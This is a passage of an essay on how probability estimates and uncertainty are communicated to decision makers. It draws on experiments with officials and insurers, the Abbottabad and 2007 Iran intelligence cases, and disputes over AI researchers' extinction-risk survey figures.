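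An official list of terms would have prevented this only if Kennedy had understood the words as the list defined them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that lists built from evidence of how people interpret the words were better understood than those the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence were using. Even a well-understood word can cover a wide range of probabilities, though, as the IPCC's "likely" does.

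Many officials resist stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that decision makers will treat a figure such as 65% as more scientific than it is and act rashly on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers of about colonel's rank, and on 3,017 members of the public. In the first of two experiments, people read invented cases, such as a proposed raid to free hostages who might not be at the suspected location. Some saw the probabilities in words ("likely") and others in numbers (65%). They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

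The 199 officials who judged only the hostage raid were more cautious when given numbers instead of words. Their average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, a difference of about half a standard deviation, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The evidence is weaker for the other 208 officials, who judged three kinds of case. Numbers lowered their support for acting by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance, but the same version of the hostage case again showed a clear drop. Among 1,458 members of the public, the overall drop was 0.45 points, which is very unlikely to be chance.

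Part of the effect may come from how officers interpret the word "likely". If they take it to mean 80%, those who read "65%" had less reason to support the raid, and their caution came from reading the estimate accurately. The experiment also doesn't predict whether a number would make donors give more or less to prevent a catastrophe. In the hostage case, caution meant not risking soldiers' lives on a guess, but a donor who reads that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 35% may think the cautious choice is to fund a precaution.

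Using numbers may do more harm to the people who produce the estimates. In the second experiment, people judged how likely it was that, for example, Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who had to use percentages expressed more unjustified certainty, especially if they were bad at the task. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a later study with about nine times as many officials, found no meaningful difference in overconfidence between words and numbers. It collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time.

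Such officials also read official estimates and will compare any published figure with their own hunches. In a survey, about 96% of them would have been more accurate if they had been less certain in every answer. They answered quickly, so the results show their instincts rather than what they would conclude after a briefing. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence, and an institution that briefs policymakers could try something similar before showing them its own figures.

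### Whether ranges cost trust

Organisations often leave out their uncertainty because they expect readers to trust them less for admitting it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in five experiments with 5,780 people that this fear is mostly unfounded if organisations express the uncertainty in numbers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). In one experiment, people read that an official report put unemployment in the UK at 1,484,000. Some saw only this number, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average effects across the four online experiments, in standard deviations.

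| Change in | With a numerical range | With a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number, as it should, but barely affected trust in the people responsible for it. In the fifth experiment, the BBC News website showed readers different versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty, but the range had no measurable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Adding a range to migration statistics affected people who disliked immigration in the same way as others, although they trusted the statistics less.

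Including a central figure with a range does affect readers' trust. In an experiment with about 1,200 people, a news article reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is nearly 13 times the bottom, so it is proportionally wider than the four Open Philanthropy staff members' range of 6% to 50%. Readers who saw the range next to the central figure trusted the number about as much as readers who saw no range. Those who saw only the range trusted it about half a point less on a seven-point scale. Open Philanthropy published its panel's range without a median, the format that did worse in this experiment.

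AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of this research concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers "when talking to the public is fine". AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the experiments concerned present and past facts, such as how many tigers are left in India, which somebody could in principle count. Van der Bles and her co-authors treat uncertainty about the future as a separate matter, and cite a large literature in which people making decisions dislike it.

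### A shared range and a contradiction

Suppose an insurer asks two firms how likely a flood is to damage a house next year. Both might answer "between 0.5% and 2%", or one might answer 0.5% and the other 2%. An insurer with no reason to prefer either firm could use the average of 1.25% in both cases. But firms that give the same range agree that the question is hard, while firms that give different precise answers contradict each other, and the insurer may wonder which of them is incompetent.

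Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether professionals treat a range that experts agree on differently from conflicting estimates. They asked 80 people at American insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries, what they would charge to insure homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each damaged home. The respondents were given risk estimates from two firms, which either gave the same range, contradicted each other, or both put the risk at exactly 1%.

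For a one-year policy, the insurers charged on average 25% more when the firms gave the same range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms contradicted each other. The researchers attribute this to a dislike of ambiguity. However, 1% is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, and their ordinary average is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the two numbers would also have charged 25% more. The researchers ran a further test to allow for this, but in their manuscript they put the expected loss at $1,125 per home, when the average implies $1,250. The median prices rose by at least 50%, which averaging can't explain, so the insurers probably did dislike the ambiguity to some extent.

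Insurers charged only 4.5% more for a contradiction than for a shared range, a difference that could easily be chance. They charged 8.5% more for a contradiction about floods and 13.9% more for one about hurricanes, though neither difference was statistically significant. For fire they charged 8.3% less, which was just significant. The results provide little evidence that insurers charge much more for a contradiction than for a shared range.

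The clearer difference was in whom the insurers blamed. Insurers were more likely to say the task was very difficult when the firms gave a shared range than when both said 1%. When the firms contradicted each other about fire, 44% of insurers agreed that at least one firm had not done its work very well, compared with 15% when both said 1%. Contradictions about floods and hurricanes had no clear effect on this answer. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they presumably expect experts to agree about them. Nobody has such data on existential catastrophe, and readers who understand this may forgive experts for disagreeing.

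An organisation that publishes "6% to 50%" can unintentionally suggest that its staff agree on that range when their estimates conflict. If its readers resemble these insurers, the organisation would lose little by adding that the numbers come from colleagues who disagree.

Policymakers seem to use information about analysts' confidence and disagreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, gave 223 officials at the US National War College cases in which analysts put the chance that hostages were in a certain compound at 60% or 75%. The analysts also reported whether they had much reliable evidence, whether their disagreement was "minimal" or "significant", and whether more investigation could change their assessment. Each of these affected how the officials judged the proposed action, but a single label such as "low confidence" combines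 all three.

Readers may also combine the experts' numbers differently from a pooling formula. *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) found in two experiments that the attitudes to ambiguity that affect people's decisions also affect how they combine beliefs.

### The compound in Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on journalists' accounts of a March meeting at which Obama's advisers told him how likely they thought it was that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some went as low as 40% or 30%. The lowest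 estimate came from a "red team", a group of analysts told to challenge the evidence.

Obama asked why the estimates differed. Morell explained that everyone was working from the same intelligence. The counterterrorism officials trusted their methods because of their recent successes, whereas Morell had become wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons.

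Obama complained that the discussion had offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". By most accounts he concluded that the odds were about 50/50. A week after the raid he told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation", in an interview replayed by the public radio station WUSF (2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's estimate of 50% was too low. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, their average is 69%. The red team's 40% deserved less weight because its job was to be sceptical, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. The median of the four figures is 70%, and their geometric pool is 75%. Obama could have reached 50% only by giving extra weight to the lowest estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest two explanations: people tend to shade probabilities towards caution, and they often say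 "fifty-fifty" when a question is complicated.

Obama may have said 50% to mean that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not to give odds at which he would bet. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, argues for this reading and disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's interpretation, citing Obama's remark about disguised uncertainty.

A choice shows only whether the decision-maker's probability is above or below a threshold, so Friedman and Zeckhauser go too far when they also argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number for anyone who has to choose. Obama ordered the raid, so if he did put the probability at 50%, his threshold was no higher than that, and a figure of 69% would have led to the same decision. The pooling error, if it was one, would have mattered only if his threshold had been between the two figures,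 at 60% for example.

Whether Obama could learn more may have mattered more to his decision than the exact probability. In the autumn of 2010 he asked the agencies to look for other ways to find out who lived in the compound. By the spring they had none left to try, and the longer he waited, the more likely the occupants were to notice the surveillance or leave. In their 2017 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser call this change decisive.

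"Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability" (2014) recommends that analysts give a decision maker a single probability and say how much it might change with further work. The second part is excellent advice. But if President Obama had heard only "69%" as the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, he would have had no reason to ask why Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, was so much less sure than the team leader. Morell later described that conversation as important to the decision. Giving Obama a pooled figure along with the individual estimates would have served him better than giving him either alone.

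Bin Laden was in the compound, but we can infer little from this about who had judged the evidence best. The team leader had thought it 95% likely and Morell 60%, so the outcome was only about 1.6 times as likely on the team leader's estimate as on Morell's.

### The first sentence on Iran

President Bush had to interpret two judgements about nuclear programmes in 2007. The first concerned a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told Bush that it was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he couldn't find its other parts, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. Waiting also carried little risk, since analysts believed the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb.

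Bush could understand both the probability and the confidence level because Hayden explained them to him in person. Written reports that put both in one sentence have confused senior readers.

The November 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme reached a much wider audience. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes how carefully the National Intelligence Council had prepared it after the failure over Iraq. The estimate had 140 pages, 1,500 source notes, an annex of alternative explanations, and a box defining terms such as "likely" and "high confidence". Its summary began with the judgement, made with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

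A footnote to that sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding Iran's declared civilian enrichment. In the next clause, the agencies judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. These qualifications were important because enrichment was the main target of American policy and UN sanctions. The supply of enriched uranium would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb, and the agencies had not changed their estimate of when it might be able to.

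The authors had written for senior officials who already knew all this. The agency heads put the halt first because it was the most significant change from earlier estimates, and the new analytic standards required them to point out such changes. On 27 November they also decided not to publish any of the document. But the previous estimate's conclusions were public, and the White House expected the new ones to leak, so Bush decided within days to release the summary, which came out on 3 December.

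Public reaction focused mostly on the estimate's first clause. Reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years, and Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory". Bush, who found the opening "eye-popping", later wrote that it had weakened support for new sanctions in Europe, Russia and China. Yet the drafters had concluded that Iran stopped the work mainly because of international pressure. Treverton doesn't measure how much the estimate changed other governments' policies, so the evidence for its effect on sanctions comes largely from Bush's account.

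The judgement held up, and intelligence chiefs were still reaffirming it in early 2012. The box of definitions couldn't prevent the confusion, which came from the phrase "nuclear weapons program" and not from "high confidence". Treverton concludes that authors should assume their key judgements will become public. He also says this summary should have opened with a warning about what it did not cover.

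Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, wanted the agencies to show how important each question was as well as how sure they were of the answer. He suggested a pie chart in which Iran's enrichment would get a larger slice than its work on weapons.

If a funder opens with "our staff put the risk of existential catastrophe at 35%" and explains only in a footnote that this includes permanent disempowerment, many readers will remember a 35% chance that everyone dies. The funder should put the definition in the same sentence as the number.

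### The charge that AI surveys exaggerate

When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey of AI researchers, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question had also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 5% was only the median answer. Some AI researchers objected to both the survey and the headlines, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes their objections.

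Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. For some, respondents had to suppose that somebody will build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

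Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and other organisations associated with effective altruism.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In response to the charge of bias, she said that she had written a detailed piece on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. Her team had also invited people from more conferences than in earlier surveys and tried to get more of them to answer.

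The worry about who answered is serious. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778 (14%) took part. The share of those invited who would have put the risk at 5% or more could be anywhere from about 7%, if everyone who didn't answer would have put it lower, to 93%, if none of them would have. The true share is presumably well inside these limits, but the survey can't establish where.

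The objection to conditional questions is weaker. Asking what would happen if somebody built such machines is legitimate, provided that anyone who quotes the answer also states the condition. Funding is a reason to check the questions, which AI Impacts published, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

Dietterich's doubt that the estimates rest on careful analysis is harder to answer, because changing the answer format moved the public's median estimate of extinction from 2% to 1 in 30 million. However, a badly founded estimate can be too low as well as too high. The critics gave good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk, but they didn't show that a better survey would produce a smaller number. Policymakers can still use the result as evidence that a substantial number of AI researchers don't dismiss the danger.

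### Money and careers

It is much harder to show that a published risk estimate has changed where money goes or affected anyone's career. The officials and insurers in the experiments made hypothetical choices, and the BBC's readers only rated their trust. The effect on donors could be larger or smaller than these results suggest.

The best evidence in funders' own records comes from Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important for giving AI such a high priority. This is direct evidence that a probability mattered to a funder's plans. But the estimate was the funder's own and concerned when transformative AI would arrive, so it doesn't show that publishing a risk figure persuaded anyone else. There is also no public evidence that the superforecasters' much lower estimates changed Open Philanthropy's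 own.

The Future Fund collapsed before its published thresholds could provide a test. The changes in 80,000 Hours' estimates don't provide one either, because AI advanced rapidly between its three profiles, and any change in its readers' career choices over those years could have had many causes besides the new estimates.

Claims about influence often rest on plausible arguments about how people react, rather than on measurements of what people did. For example, Van Erven thinks that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent harms, and Bensinger thought that cautious minimum estimates give the public a skewed picture.

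A charity could test how the choice of figure affects small donors by showing some visitors to its donation page the AI researchers' median of 5% and others their mean of 16.2%, each clearly labeled, and comparing the gifts. If 2% of visitors normally donate and the higher figure would raise this to 2.5%, the charity would need about 14,000 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

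That won't work for a handful of very rich donors. Before showing them an estimate, a funder could instead ask each of them to write down how they would divide their giving, then ask again afterwards and check a year later where the money went. Career advisers could do the same with the jobs people apply for.
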